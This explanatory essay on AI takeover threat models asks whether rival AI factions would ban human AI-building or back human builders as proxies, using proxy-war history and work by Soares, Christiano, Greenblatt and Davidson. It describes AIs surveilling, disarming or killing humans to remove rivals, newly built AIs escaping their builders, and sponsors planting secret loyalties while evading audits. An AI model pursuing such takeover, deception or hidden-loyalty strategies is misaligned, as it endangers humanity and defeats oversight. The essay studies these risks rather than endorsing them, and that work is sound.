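# Would rival AI factions jointly stop humans from building AI, or back human builders as proxies?

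## What is being asked, and why might AIs care whether humans can build AI?

Writing about the long-run dangers of artificial intelligence often describes a single AI system that outgrows everything else and takes control of the world. A smaller body of work considers a world with several powerful AI systems that have different goals and cannot get rid of one another. Humans in such a world might be much weaker than any of the AIs but still be able to build more AIs. The question is how the existing AIs would respond. They might act together to remove that ability. Or some of them might protect and equip human groups that want to build AIs, hoping to gain an advantage over the other AIs, as great powers have often armed smaller states against a rival.

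Almost nobody has written about this exact question. The closest literature is about whether a single AI would kill humanity, or whether several AIs would side with one another against it, and its conclusions only partly apply here. The rest of the case has to rely on worked examples with invented numbers and on historical analogies, such as rival European empires choosing whether to sell guns to the peoples they were colonising.

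### The assumed world

An AI faction is one AI system, or a group of them acting for shared goals, strong enough that no rival can remove it. Ten thousand copies of one model that run a country's ports and power stations and work towards the same goals would be one faction. Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), uses nearly the same condition. Its AIs have different goals, each holds only part of the power to decide and act, and none can destroy or control another. Wu supposed that this would last for a significant time, but not forever.

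The factions are comparable in strength but need not be equal. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, a talk he posted in January 2026, AI researcher Beren Millidge distinguishes "AI monotheism", where one system ends up with all the power, from "AI polytheism", where many systems compete and cooperate in some equilibrium. He expects coalition politics in the wide gap between being "more powerful than anybody" and being "more powerful than everybody". If four factions hold 30, 25, 25 and 20 percent of the world's computing power, the largest is stronger than any other but weaker than any two others combined, so it has to bargain. Millidge's polytheism extends to trillions of AIs. A handful of factions is at the small end of that range, where one faction's choice about humans can change the outcome for everyone.

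Building capacity is the chips, power, data, designs and skill needed to train a new advanced AI. A hospital that uses somebody else's finished model has no building capacity, however much it depends on AI. A government has a good deal of it if it owns a large data centre and has engineers who know how to run a training job there. Human builders are human groups, firms or states that have this capacity or want it. A newcomer AI is one that human builders create after the factions are established, such as a model that a government finishes training two years after the factions have divided up most of the world's data centres.

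The factions could respond with joint restriction, in which they together deny humans the capacity to build AI. This doesn't require a treaty. It is also joint restriction if every faction that controls a chip factory stops selling humans the chips needed to train AI, and each continues because it sees the others doing the same. Sponsorship means that one faction gives human builders protection, hardware, designs or know-how for its own advantage. For example, a faction might ship 100,000 chips to a friendly government and guard the site, hoping that the resulting AI will take its side. The faction is then a sponsor, and the government is its client or proxy.

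Rough equality among the AIs does not by itself help humans. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that a catastrophe does not require one dominant system. Many AIs of similar ability could compete and cooperate in complicated ways and still leave people with no say. He compares this to the situation of chimpanzees, who have no power even though no single person or institution rules the world. He calls humans' position "tenuous" once nearly all the most capable systems seek power in unintended ways and those systems drive most scientific and economic growth.

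The chimpanzee comparison fails in one important respect, because chimpanzees can't make anything that might unseat a human government, whereas humans who can still build AI could, at least in principle, create a new rival to the existing AI factions.

### Why an established AI might fear human builders

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, states the fear most plainly. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) explains why an AI that was indifferent to humans would wipe them out. Much of his answer is that living things and the sun hold energy that the AI could put to other uses. He also argues that people who have just built one superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, have shown that they can do it, and the next one they build might be a match for the first even though the people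 themselves may not be.

An AI in that position could try to secure everything it owns against whatever humans come up with next. It could watch humans closely enough to catch and stop every attempt, even as clever people tried to evade the surveillance. Or it could remove the humans. Soares judges removal easier than either alternative. "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" he asks. MIRI likewise argues that humans could threaten a superintelligence by building a second one with different goals, and that an AI with an easy way to get rid of all rivals permanently would probably take it.

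This argument compares the resources that different options would take, so it depends on how much watching humans would require. One commenter on Soares's post thought that several superintelligent guards for every living human would take few resources compared with keeping that human alive, and that the total would be far below a trillionth of what such an AI society owned. The guards would just be a few more copies of machinery that the AIs already had everywhere.

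AIs could also take people's chips and leave them alive, an option between watching people and killing them. Soares considered something like this in the same discussion, a future in which humans survive but stay "shackled forever to a low tech level", and gave it a low probability. He did not explain why taking the hardware would be harder than killing people, and there is some reason to think it would be easier. Carlsmith notes that chip factories cost billions of dollars and that large-scale manufacturing is hard to hide. He was writing about a rogue AI hiding from humans, but human builders hiding from AIs would face the same problems, and the AIs would be better at spotting them.

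Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, answered Soares with estimates. He guessed that killing humanity would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and that keeping the Earth fit for people might slow its expansion by about a month. Even a moderately advanced AI civilisation, he added, could reduce the chance of serious inconvenience from humans to well below one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Because these amounts are so small, Christiano argued, even the slightest preference for or against human survival would outweigh anything the AI stood to gain in resources.

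Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover kills billions at nearer 50 percent than 99, and he thought conflict between AIs was the most likely reason for the killing. A delay of a couple of days hardly matters to AIs as a whole, but it can decide which of two equally matched AIs at war ends up with most of everything, so one of them may grab what it needs from humans. He added that weak AI systems might find it hard to make sure that humans were no threat without killing them.

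Soares replied that he did not expect drawn-out fights over resources, and attributed the disagreement to their different views of how easily a single AI can gain a decisive advantage. In a world of lasting factions, by assumption, no AI has done so. Christiano's exception for drawn-out fights therefore fits that world better than his reassuring case, in which the AIs have already won and can easily be generous.

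Ryan Greenblatt took up the same question two years later in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), published by the AI safety research group Redwood Research. He guessed that if misaligned AIs, meaning AIs that act flagrantly against their developers' intentions, seized effectively all power, about half of the people then living would die in expectation, with a 25 percent chance of human extinction. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so his numbers are best read as showing which dangers he thinks are larger. He attributes 15 percentage points of the extinction risk to industrial expansion that kills humans as a by-product. If industrial expansion has not already caused extinction, he estimates a 5 percent chance that AIs would cause it by killing people to take or keep power.

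Soares's worry about rival builders falls mostly under that 5 percent. Greenblatt suggests that an AI might take over without gaining full power and, because humans still threatened it slightly, might then exterminate most of them to improve its odds of staying in power. He thinks such deaths are more likely the weaker the AIs are. The assumed factions are weak in this sense, since by definition none of them has full power.

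Two of Greenblatt's other remarks bear on a world with several AIs. He says a mild wish to spare humans might achieve nothing if different AIs were in a massive industrial race and could not coordinate, and if sparing people would take a substantial share of any one AI's resources. He also says killing fewer people might benefit an AI by helping it keep human allies through a transitional period. He does not develop this second point, but it is the closest anyone in this exchange comes to a motive for sponsoring human builders.

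John Clark Levin, in a later response to Greenblatt, expects either relatively few deaths or complete extinction and not much in between, partly because humans would fight back. If he is right about the fighting, humans would use their ability to build AI, among other things, to fight, so the AIs would have reason to deal with that ability early.

None of these estimates rests on data. If they are roughly right, an AI in secure control of the world could let people live while giving up little, and there are good reasons to doubt that it would kill them. Those reasons are much weaker evidence that it would let people build AI. The safeguards that make killing unnecessary take few resources, and they would also make it easy to shut down a training run, so an AI persuaded by Christiano that it need not kill people might well still restrict what they build.

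### What changes when there are several factions

Soares and MIRI describe the motive for stopping humans from building AI in the case of a single AI that faces humanity alone. For that AI, a newcomer would be the second superintelligence and its only serious rival. If six factions already exist, the newcomer would be the seventh, and each faction has to consider how much the newcomer would hurt the others as well as itself. The harm to its rivals could give a faction a reason to back the human builders, even though the harm to itself is a reason to stop them.

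Suppose factions A and B each control half of the world's computing power, and a newcomer AI would end up with 20 percent, taking 5 points from A and 15 from B. That would leave A with 45 percent and B with 35. A would have less than before, but it would lead B, the one rival that was in a position to destroy it, by ten points. If A cares about the size of its own share, it should want the human builders stopped. If it mostly fears B, it may want them to succeed and may be willing to help. B would want them stopped whether it cares about its own share or fears A. If the newcomer instead took 10 points from each, A and B would have the same reason to prevent it, and the single-AI argument would apply unchanged, except that two factions would share the effort.

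Wu suggests that some AIs may believe human extinction would benefit their rivals more than themselves, and may step in to prevent it. An AI might also deal with its rivals before it turned to humans, who could use the time to recover and quietly build up their strength. Wu gives no model or case to show how probable this is. The same reasoning applies easily to humans building AI, because a faction that would prevent extinction to deny its rivals an advantage would also have reason to block a ban on human building that favoured those rivals. Other writers, including Thane Ruthenis, have drawn the opposite conclusion from a similar starting point. Ruthenis's *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* also describes many AIs of similar ability, with no laboratory far ahead.

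Guarding human laboratories takes few resources, but having several AI factions also complicates it. A single AI would control every guard, but if there were six, the guard at a given laboratory would work for only one of them and could let a training run finish instead of stopping it.

### Three possible outcomes

The factions may jointly stop humans from building AI. People might then live well and use AI all day, but they could not build a new one, and any influence they had would depend on what the factions allowed.

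Rival AI factions may end up sponsoring human builders. Some humans would then keep the capacity to build AI, in some places and on a sponsor's terms. This is not obviously good for the sponsored builders, since every faction except their sponsor can target them. Sponsorship can also exist alongside a ban, because a faction may sign an agreement in public and supply builders in secret.

The factions may instead be indifferent to humans building AI, because new AIs would not matter to them. They would then leave human builders alone, as a government leaves a model-rocket club alone. This indifference would not guarantee human safety, since a faction that does not care what humans train may not care what happens to their farmland either.

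The question matters only if an AI built by humans could affect the established factions. If they were too far ahead for that, neither banning human builders nor sponsoring them would be worth the effort. A newcomer could make a difference more easily among rival factions than against a single dominant AI, because it would not have to defeat anyone. If two coalitions were almost equally strong, it would only need to be strong enough to tip the balance, or to look as if it might become so. Nobody knows whether the best AI humans could build would stay close enough to the factions to do this, so any analysis of joint restriction and sponsorship has to assume that it would.

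## Why would an AI faction back human builders instead of building for itself?

An AI faction that wants a new AI on its side can build one itself. If it is better at AI research than any human, it will build a stronger AI with 100,000 chips than a human laboratory would, finish it sooner, and choose its goals. To back human builders instead, the faction would need a reason that outweighs these advantages.

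AI systems already do much of the work of building AI. The *Technical primer* published by the British government's AI Security Institute in November 2026 describes AI agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, though people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Favaro and Clark (2026), both of Anthropic, wrote in *When AI builds itself* that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Anthropic's model Claude could match or outperform skilled humans at running well-specified experiments, but no AI could yet develop its own successor without human help. The factions would be far more capable than these systems, so it is hard to see why they would need human researchers even for judgement.

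A human laboratory in such a world would also need AI help to build anything useful. If the sponsor provided that help, it would be doing most of the building itself, so it must want something from the humans other than good engineering.

### Why states use proxies

States face a similar choice between fighting an enemy directly and backing rebels to do it. In the 1980s, the United States funded the Contra rebels in Nicaragua instead of invading. *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations* (Salehyan, 2010) treats such support as hiring an agent. It reports that of 285 rebel groups active since 1945, 134 had an explicit or widely accepted link with a foreign government, and another 30 had an alleged one.

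Salehyan gives several reasons for delegating a war to rebels. The sponsor loses none of its own soldiers. Other governments often overlook support for rebels, because nobody can be sure who started the rebellion or who directs it. Rebels know the terrain and the people, they give the war a local "face", and if they win they can govern the territory themselves. Berman (2021) gives a simpler explanation in *Book Talk*, an interview about *Proxy Wars*, the 2019 book he edited with David Lake. A power wants something done, such as suppressing the Islamic State in Syria, but is reluctant to send troops, so it gives a local ally incentives to do it.

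Deniability and the appearance of a local effort carry over to AI factions better than the other reasons states back rebels, because they depend on who appears to be acting and not on who is more competent. Rebels know their own terrain better than a foreign army does, but human builders know less about training AI than their sponsor. Delegating to them saves no soldiers' lives, and it saves no chips because a less skilled laboratory needs at least as many.

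Two of Salehyan's conjectures count against sponsorship. He expects states to use their own forces when the stakes are high, because a proxy may not do what its sponsor wants, and few projects have higher stakes than a new advanced AI. He also expects strong states to use proxies mostly against weaker ones, which are less able to retaliate, but the AI factions are comparable in strength. Salehyan left these conjectures for others to test. If they are right, a faction will build for itself unless something stops it or a human project offers something its own cannot.

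### A way round limits on the factions' own building

An agreement among the factions could stop one from building for itself. Suppose four factions each fear that another's next model will upset the balance of power, so they agree not to train models above a certain size and inspect one another's data centres. One of them then sends 50,000 chips through a chain of trading companies to a government whose engineers already run large training jobs. If inspectors find the site, the faction can say the project belongs to the government.

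Salehyan suggests that legal bans on violating other countries' territory may have made proxy wars more attractive in this way. In March 2008, Colombian forces crossed into Ecuador to attack a camp of the FARC, a Colombian rebel group. Governments in the region promptly condemned the border crossing, but did not condemn Venezuela and Ecuador, despite evidence that they had been supporting the rebels. A limit that applied only to the factions' own training runs would similarly leave them free to back human builders.

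The gap exists only if the agreement omits human projects or polices them less strictly. Others also have to believe that the humans could have got that far alone. As AIs pull further ahead of humans, human builders need more help from their sponsor, but that help becomes easier to infer. If human engineers would need ten years to train a model of a certain quality and the government finishes in one, the other factions will conclude that it had help.

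Deniability also makes it harder to direct the client. *Indirect Governance at War* (Heinkelmann-Wild and Mehrl, 2021) distinguishes "hands-on" support, which lets a state control the rebels, from "hands-off" support, which lets it plausibly deny involvement. A faction that chose hands-off support could not station copies of itself at the site to check each stage of training, even though the training would determine the new AI's goals. If the faction had limited its own building because it was unsure whether a successor would share its goals, it would have even less reason to trust one that humans had trained out of its sight.

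### Land, hardware and labour that humans control

A faction may know how to build an AI but lack the land, the chip plant or the people to maintain the power lines. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate how long that could last. Cotra works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Lee is a journalist who has covered robotics. They discuss "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI with enough mines, factories, chip plants and robots to keep growing if every human died.

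Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not arrive within ten years, and *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) called five to ten years plausible. Lee puts the chance within 20 years below 10 percent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens. One of his reasons is that chipmaking depends on knowledge nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks, he says, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the plants. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on that knowledge because it is profitable, or that AIs will work it out by trial and error.

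Until AIs are self-sufficient, several factions might compete for human cooperation. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) calculates how large a share of resources humans could gain from this competition. The model assumes that the AIs care nothing for humans and that humans can work with only one of them. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that an AI could produce without human cooperation. If an AI wins that cooperation by giving humans a share x of all resources, it keeps 1 − x of its full output. If it loses, it produces θ. Each AI will raise its offer until it would end up with the same amount whether it wins or loses, which happens when x = 1 − θ.

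If an AI could produce 70 percent of its full output alone, competition among bidders could raise the human share to at most 30 percent. At 95 percent, the limit is 5 percent. Once AIs can do everything without humans, the limit is zero, however many bidders there are.

Humans can also compete with one another for deals with AIs. Mohseni shows that if several identical human groups can supply what an AI needs, each ends up with only what it would have had without a deal. For example, six countries with equally good sites for data centres would undercut one another. A country with the only working plant for a certain kind of chip would have a far better bargaining position, as long as no faction could build another plant.

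Humans in Mohseni's model receive resources, not the ability to train AIs. A faction that needs human labor, such as mining, doesn't need those workers to know how to train a model. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which an AI makes the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces do physical jobs as instructed. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything humans can at a reasonable cost. He guesses that it would take tens of millions of people, while Cotra raises the possibility that thousands would be enough.

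Human labour therefore gives a faction a reason to feed and protect people, but not to equip them to build AI unless they demand that in return for their work. A government that owns the only suitable chip plant might be able to demand it. It could refuse to export any chips and offer a joint training project on its own soil.

Legal title to land or hardware is weaker, because it matters only while somebody enforces it or taking the property by force would be more trouble than paying for it. Salehyan notes that states use local rebels partly to avoid controlling a conquered population and repairing war damage. A faction might pay human owners for the same reason. Robots that could guard and run the site would remove most of that trouble.

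*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) says this dependence could also end entirely if AI systems learn to maintain and replicate themselves with less human help. In another post, Ajeya Cotra describes a stage well beyond bare self-sufficiency, at which humans would be "worse than useless" for mining ore, generating energy or any other physical goal. At that stage, no faction would sponsor human builders for their property or labor.

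### Trouble for a rival

A faction might want humans to build an AI because that AI would harm a rival. Faction A, for instance, gains on faction B if the new AI takes more computing power from B than from A. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig has argued that states exported nuclear technology for a similar reason.

Backing human builders might help a faction even if they never finish an AI. According to Salehyan, states support rebels to weaken and distract an enemy, sometimes in preparation for a direct attack. They may give rebels just enough to survive, because a long, low-level insurgency already hurts the enemy and because rebels strong enough to win might stop fearing the loss of their sponsor. Suppose faction A spends half a percent of its resources on a human laboratory that never trains a working model, while faction B spends 3 percent watching the laboratory and preparing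 for what it might produce. A has still gained from the arrangement because B has diverted a larger share of its resources.

These numbers are right only if the laboratory is a bigger problem for B than for A. That is easier to arrange with guerrillas, who mostly stay near one border, than with an AI, which its builders can copy to the other side of the world. The laboratory could still be a bigger problem for B if B earned most of its income from a service that the new AI would also sell, or if the client government had an old quarrel with B. A could also make trouble for B by training its own AI or sabotaging B's power supply, so it would prefer human builders only if those options were riskier or an agreement ruled them out.

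If Christiano is right that guarding against humans would take few resources, an unprotected human laboratory would hardly distract B, which would shut it down. The laboratory ties up B's resources only because A defends it, and as AIs pull further ahead of humans, more of the burden on B has to come from A's defence. At some point A might as well confront B without the humans.

### Allies that rivals compete for

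Human groups might also be useful allies. In the example of the four factions with 30, 25, 25 and 20 percent of the world's computing power, each side would have 50 percent if the largest and smallest combined against the other two. A human government with computing power equal to even 1 percent of the factions' total could then decide which side was larger, so both sides would have a reason to seek its support.

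Clients can benefit from this kind of contest. Salehyan cites UNITA, an Angolan rebel group that received help from the United States, South Africa and other African countries. This made it less dependent on any one of them. A group with several sponsors can ask for more help with fewer conditions. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) mentions that humans might play advanced AIs off against one another, but does not develop the idea because such interactions are hard to formalise.

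As Mohseni puts it, competition between factions determines the price of what humans supply but does not create demand for it. In the example, the demand comes from the government's chips and from the two sides being almost equal. If the humans' chips were a thousandth of a percent of the total, far fewer contests would be close enough for them to matter.

The humans must also be able to change sides. A government whose power grid runs on faction A's software can hardly threaten to join faction B. And the factions must bid against each other, which they may not do if they can agree on a common offer. Mohseni notes that copies of one model, or AIs run by one developer, may bargain as a single party.

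AI factions could compete hard for human support without helping humans build AI. A faction can offer medicine, money or a promise of defence. Humans might prefer the ability to build AI because they would keep it after the alliance ended, but that gives the faction a good reason to offer something else.

### A builder that others trust

A faction might back human builders to get an AI that its rivals would also accept, which it cannot build itself, however skilled it is. Suppose A and B share a power grid and want an AI to run it and settle disputes over who gets how much. B would reject an AI that A had trained, and A would reject one from B. Both might accept one from a human laboratory that they could both inspect. They would choose the laboratory because it belonged to neither of them, even if A were the better engineer. A might also want human builders to make an AI for people or smaller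 AI systems that distrust all the factions.

The nearest parallel in research on proxies is the use of local rebels for their legitimacy. Foreign troops often look illegitimate to the people they occupy, but local rebels may not, provided they seem to be acting for themselves. Salehyan writes that during the Iran–Iraq war, the Iranian opposition group Mojahedin-e-Khalq lost credibility with many Iranians because it operated from Saddam Hussein's Iraq and took supplies from him. Heinkelmann-Wild and Mehrl list protecting rebels' local legitimacy as an advantage of hands-off support. A laboratory that got all its chips from faction A would have the same credibility problem with faction B. Getting half of them from B would avoid this.

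The humans would also have to do enough of the work themselves. The AI Security Institute points out that the more of this work AI systems do, the more each generation of AI shapes the next. If the laboratory used A's models to write its code and grade its results, B could reasonably suspect that A had influenced the new AI's goals. The humans could build without A's models and accept a less capable AI, which might be good enough to run a grid.

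This motive could outlast the need for human labour, because it only requires human builders to be independent and moderately competent, even if AIs are better at everything. It would weaken if factions could inspect each other's models and verify their goals directly, because the better engineer of A and B could then build the AI and the other could check the result.

### How much a sponsor has to give

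Sponsorship can range from a promise of defence to complete freedom to build. The forms below are listed roughly in order of how much the sponsor gives away, starting with the least.

| What the sponsor gives | Example | What the humans can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from attack | The faction warns rivals not to strike a country's data centres | Keep whatever building capacity they already have |
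| Access to a finished AI | The faction runs a model for the government on its own servers | Use AI, but not train it |
| Hardware | The faction ships 100,000 chips | Run large training jobs, if they already know how |
| Designs and training know-how | The faction teaches human engineers its methods | Train better AIs, and teach other people to do it |
| Freedom to build independently | The faction sets no conditions on what they train | Build an AI with goals the faction has not approved |

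A faction that wants workers can stop at the second row, giving humans protection and the use of a good model in return for mining or repairing cables. The same offer may be enough to keep an ally. A faction that wants to distract a rival may also need to provide hardware, but it can withhold the know-how that would let the humans finish building their AI.

A faction could secretly train an AI at a government-owned site without teaching humans how to repeat the work. It could bring its own designs, carry out the training itself and take the methods away afterwards, so the government's engineers would learn little. This would give the faction more control, but also leave more evidence of its involvement.

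The help in the early rows is also easier to reverse. A faction can switch off a model on its own servers the same afternoon, and it can stop replacing chips as they wear out, but it cannot make engineers forget what it taught them. The introduction to *Proxy War*, a book on indirect intervention, distinguishes donating help, which gives up control over how the recipient uses it, from a proxy relationship, which keeps the state in charge but demands more involvement. Berman criticises the United States for naively giving proxies unconditional aid. In six of the nine cases in his book, sponsors who saw their proxies cheating tightened incentives and monitoring and got them to comply. A faction could do that easily if it renewed the builders' access each month, but it would have hardly any such leverage over knowledge it had already handed over.

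A laboratory that is supposed to be neutral is the exception. If A can switch off the laboratory's computers or veto its plans, B has no reason to trust the AI it builds, so the humans need hardware, skill and freedom that A cannot take away. A would back such a laboratory only if it wanted a trusted AI enough to give up control of the people building it.

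## What risks does a backed human builder create for its sponsor and for the other factions?

A faction that gives human builders chips and training methods has to rely on them to use these as it intended. Political scientists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal gives a task and the means to do it to an agent whose aims differ from its own and whose conduct it can't fully see. Researchers mostly use the idea to study lawful institutions, but Byman and Kreps (2010), in *Agents of Destruction?*, applied it to states that sponsor terrorist groups. Backing human builders adds a further difficulty because the AI they build is also an agent.

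### Choosing, watching and punishing a client

Salehyan describes two risks of supporting rebels. A sponsor may choose a bad group because it cannot tell beforehand how competent or reliable the group is. Once it has support, the group may pocket the money, disobey orders or turn its weapons on the sponsor. Sponsors try to prevent these problems by screening groups, monitoring them and punishing those that misbehave.

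A human builder could turn against the AI faction that backed it, as the Congolese rebel Laurent Kabila turned against Rwanda. Che Guevara, whom Cuba sent to help Kabila in the 1960s, decided he was too fond of drink and women and advised against supporting him. Rwanda backed him anyway in the 1990s. Kabila overthrew the government of Zaire, expelled his Rwandan advisers and armed rebels fighting Rwanda's government, as his predecessor had done. An AI faction could screen people much more thoroughly than Cuba did, for instance by reading everything a laboratory's engineers had written online. But it would still have to guess what they would want once they had a powerful AI, which they might not know themselves. An election could also remove the government that had made the deal.

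Salehyan distinguishes two ways for sponsors to monitor rebels, "police patrols", such as advisers who live with a rebel unit, and "fire alarms", where other people report misconduct. Clients can also report on one another. Heinkelmann-Wild and Mehrl describe how Syria, in the 1970s and 1980s, set Palestinian armed groups against each other and moved its support between them. A faction could back three laboratories and reward each for informing on the others, but each additional laboratory would increase the risk of ending up with an AI the faction did not want.

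Sponsors usually punish a disobedient proxy by withdrawing help. This works on rebels because they need ammunition for as long as they are fighting. A laboratory needs its sponsor's chips only until it finishes training a model. It can then copy the model to computers elsewhere and run it on far fewer chips than training required. The sponsor's threat is therefore weakest once the laboratory has a dangerous model.

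*Fragile Proxies*, a doctoral thesis by Popovic (2014), measured how often rebels defect. The data cover 188 sponsorships between 1968 and 2012, each linking one state to one rebel group. The rebels defected at least once in 81 of them, or 43 percent, and there were 100 incidents in all. In 54 incidents, the rebels refused to fight or rejected a ceasefire or peace deal that their sponsor wanted. In the other 46, which were more severe, the rebels stopped fighting, negotiated without the sponsor's approval, joined the government they had been fighting, or attacked the sponsor's own soldiers or civilians.

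Loosely organised groups were the most likely to defect. Popovic's model gave a group with strong central leadership a 5 percent chance of defecting in a given year, compared with 9 percent for a decentralised group and 21 percent for one whose factions competed to lead it, with other conditions held at typical values. Popovic's 2017 article of the same name again found that structure was a robust predictor of defection. A national AI project run jointly by a ministry, an army and two companies might be hard to hold to a bargain for similar reasons, even if the minister who signed it meant to keep it.

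Rebels with ethnic ties to their sponsor were more than twice as likely to defect as those without. Popovic suggests that rebels with sympathisers among the sponsor's population may assume the help will never stop. Looser supervision may also be part of the explanation, since Heinkelmann-Wild and Mehrl found that states were more likely to choose hands-off support for groups with shared ethnic ties. A faction would be unwise to be less watchful of a human group just because the group professed the same goals.

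These numbers aren't the odds that a laboratory would defect. Popovic relied on public sources and warns that many defections must still be hidden in intelligence files. AI factions would also be much better than governments at watching people. But Popovic counted only defections that happened while the war and the sponsorship continued, which leaves out clients that turned on their sponsors after winning, such as Kabila. That is reasonable in a study of rebels, but a laboratory with a finished AI is in much the same position as Kabila after his victory.

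### Pakistan and Jaish-e-Mohammad

One of Popovic's cases shows how a client can endanger its sponsor abroad and at home. Pakistan's main intelligence agency, the ISI, supported militants fighting Indian rule in Kashmir. One of its favourites was Jaish-e-Mohammad, led by Masood Azhar, whom India had freed in December 1999 in exchange for the passengers of a hijacked airliner. About three quarters of the group's members were Pakistanis from northern Punjab, the region that supplies the core of Pakistan's army, and the ISI expected them to be more obedient than foreign fighters. But Azhar never firmly controlled his commanders, and the Taliban and al-Qaeda also helped the group.

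After the attacks of September 2001, Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, sided with the United States against both those backers. That December, gunmen from Jaish attacked the Indian parliament. Musharraf was reportedly unaware of the plan and furious about it, though one journalist's investigation suggested an ISI general had approved it on his own authority. India and Pakistan massed troops along their border. Musharraf banned Jaish in January 2002 but let it operate under another name, and support for it resumed within months. A faction that rejected Azhar's compromise with the government then began suicide attacks inside Pakistan. In December 2003, bombers tried to kill Musharraf twice in two weeks. Popovic attributes the attempts to militants from Jaish and other groups, with help from renegade ISI officers.

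Lashkar-e-Taiba, another group the ISI sponsored, also consisted largely of Punjabis and had its own outside funding, but it stayed loyal. Popovic attributes this to the tight control of its leader, Hafiz Saeed. Some of the evidence about both groups comes from interviews with Indian officials, who had an interest in tracing attacks to Pakistan, so the consequences are better established than who gave the orders.

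If an AI faction's copies really share the same goals, it would have no renegade officers. But it could still get into the kind of trouble Pakistan did when it came close to war over an attack that its president apparently had not ordered. If human builders used faction A's chips to attack faction B, B would have little reason to care whether A had approved.

### An AI that its builders cannot control

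Popovic explains defection partly by the length of the chain that a sponsor's orders pass through, from the state to the rebel leaders to the commanders in the field. Backing human builders adds another link, from the laboratory to its AI. The humans may stop doing what the sponsor wants, and the new AI may not do what the humans want. If each of these two links independently had an 80 percent chance of holding, the sponsor would get the AI it wanted only 64 percent of the time. A faction that trained the AI itself would face only the second risk, and could probably reduce it because it is a better engineer than the humans.

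Watching the humans more closely does little to reduce the second risk, because they may be keeping their side of the bargain and honestly believe that their AI is too. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a study from the research organisation Forethought, mentions a similar risk for human plotters, who might seize power with AI systems that only seemed to share their goals, then lose it when the systems seized power themselves. An AI that a faction relied on against a rival, built by the faction's human client, could turn on the faction in the same way.

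In the earlier example of two equal factions, a newcomer took 5 points of computing power from A and 15 from B, which put A ten points ahead. But an AI that nobody controls chooses its own targets, and it might take 15 from A and 5 from B, leaving A ten points behind. If both outcomes are equally likely, A loses ten points on average and gains no lead. Even with an 80 percent chance that the newcomer takes more from B, A loses seven points on average for an expected lead of six. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the case for harming a rival depends on controlling the result.

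The sponsor might even be an easier target for the new AI than its rivals. The AI would have been trained on A's hardware, perhaps with A's methods, and could know more about A's weaknesses than about B's. It could copy itself to other countries and offer its services to any faction that would shelter it. It could also build further AIs, and would be more skilful at this than the humans. Factions C and D would face the same risks, though they had no part in the quarrel and may never have heard of the laboratory.

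AIs that can watch all of humanity may well be able to contain an escaped model if it is small and they catch it early, since it would start out far weaker than any faction. But if a sponsor wants an AI that can hurt a rival about as strong as itself, an AI too weak to threaten the sponsor would not be much use. A sponsor can rely on containment more safely if it only wants to distract its rival and never means the builders to finish.

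### A design secretly loyal to the sponsor

The sponsor could try to make the AI work for it, whatever the builders intended. Davidson and colleagues call this a secret loyalty. The AI would appear to serve one institution while advancing someone else's interests, as a human spy does. They distinguish this from a backdoor, which changes a model's behaviour only on a few rare inputs, because a secretly loyal AI would serve the sponsor reliably and flexibly, even in situations nobody had planned for.

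Davidson and colleagues worry most about the head of an AI company, who could order the company's AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. That generation would do the same to its successors, until an army deployed one of the descendants. The first step is the hardest, because other models or human staff may notice and object. After that, the systems doing the work are loyal and will help. Davidson and colleagues also consider a foreign government, which could achieve a lot with a few insiders in a rival's project if it supported them with hacking and research. A faction that supplied a laboratory's training methods and the models that wrote its code would have an easier task than those insiders.

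An April 2025 paper reported that developers could already train AI systems to deceive users about their intentions, but that the deception was basic and easy to discover. It predicted that hidden loyalties would become easier to insert as AI took over AI research. Auditors might still find one by testing a model on a very wide range of inputs, studying the activity inside it, or searching its training data for traces. They could fail if their own AI was weaker than the AI of whoever inserted the loyalty, or if they lacked enough access to the model and its data.

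Human auditors would have much weaker AI than their sponsor, a disadvantage that rival factions would not share. B could offer the laboratory a free inspection and would be eager to report any hidden loyalty to A. But B might also invent one, and the humans would have trouble telling a false report from a true one.

If the other factions discovered that A was secretly trying to make the builders' AI obey it, A would lose much of what it hoped to gain. The others could treat the AI as a breach of any agreement to limit their own building, because it would effectively be A's new model. If A had wanted an AI that B would also trust, B would no longer trust it. A would also face the technical problem of control. Making an AI pursue A's goals is no easier in principle than making it pursue the builders' goals, and A would have to do it secretly through the builders' laboratory.

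If the AI did stay loyal to A, the humans would have gained very little, having supplied the site and electricity for an AI that belonged to A. It would give them little more independence from the factions than a rented model, and with a rented model they would know who owned it. They could even be worse off than with no AI of their own, because they might put it in charge of their power stations and defences, believing it was theirs. It also makes less sense to call the AI a human-built rival the more control A has over it.

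A could instead try to insert only a refusal to act against A, and leave the AI to serve its builders in everything else. The AI would then be valuable to its builders, and B would have much the same reason to fear it as before. This control would be much narrower than the loyalty Davidson and colleagues describe, and it might not survive if the AI escaped from its builders and could alter its own training.

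### Retaliation, and reasons to keep quiet

Suppose B discovers that A is supplying a human laboratory. B could attack the laboratory, attack A, back builders of its own, or say nothing. Research on states gives some idea of how often disputes over foreign support for rebels lead to fighting between governments.

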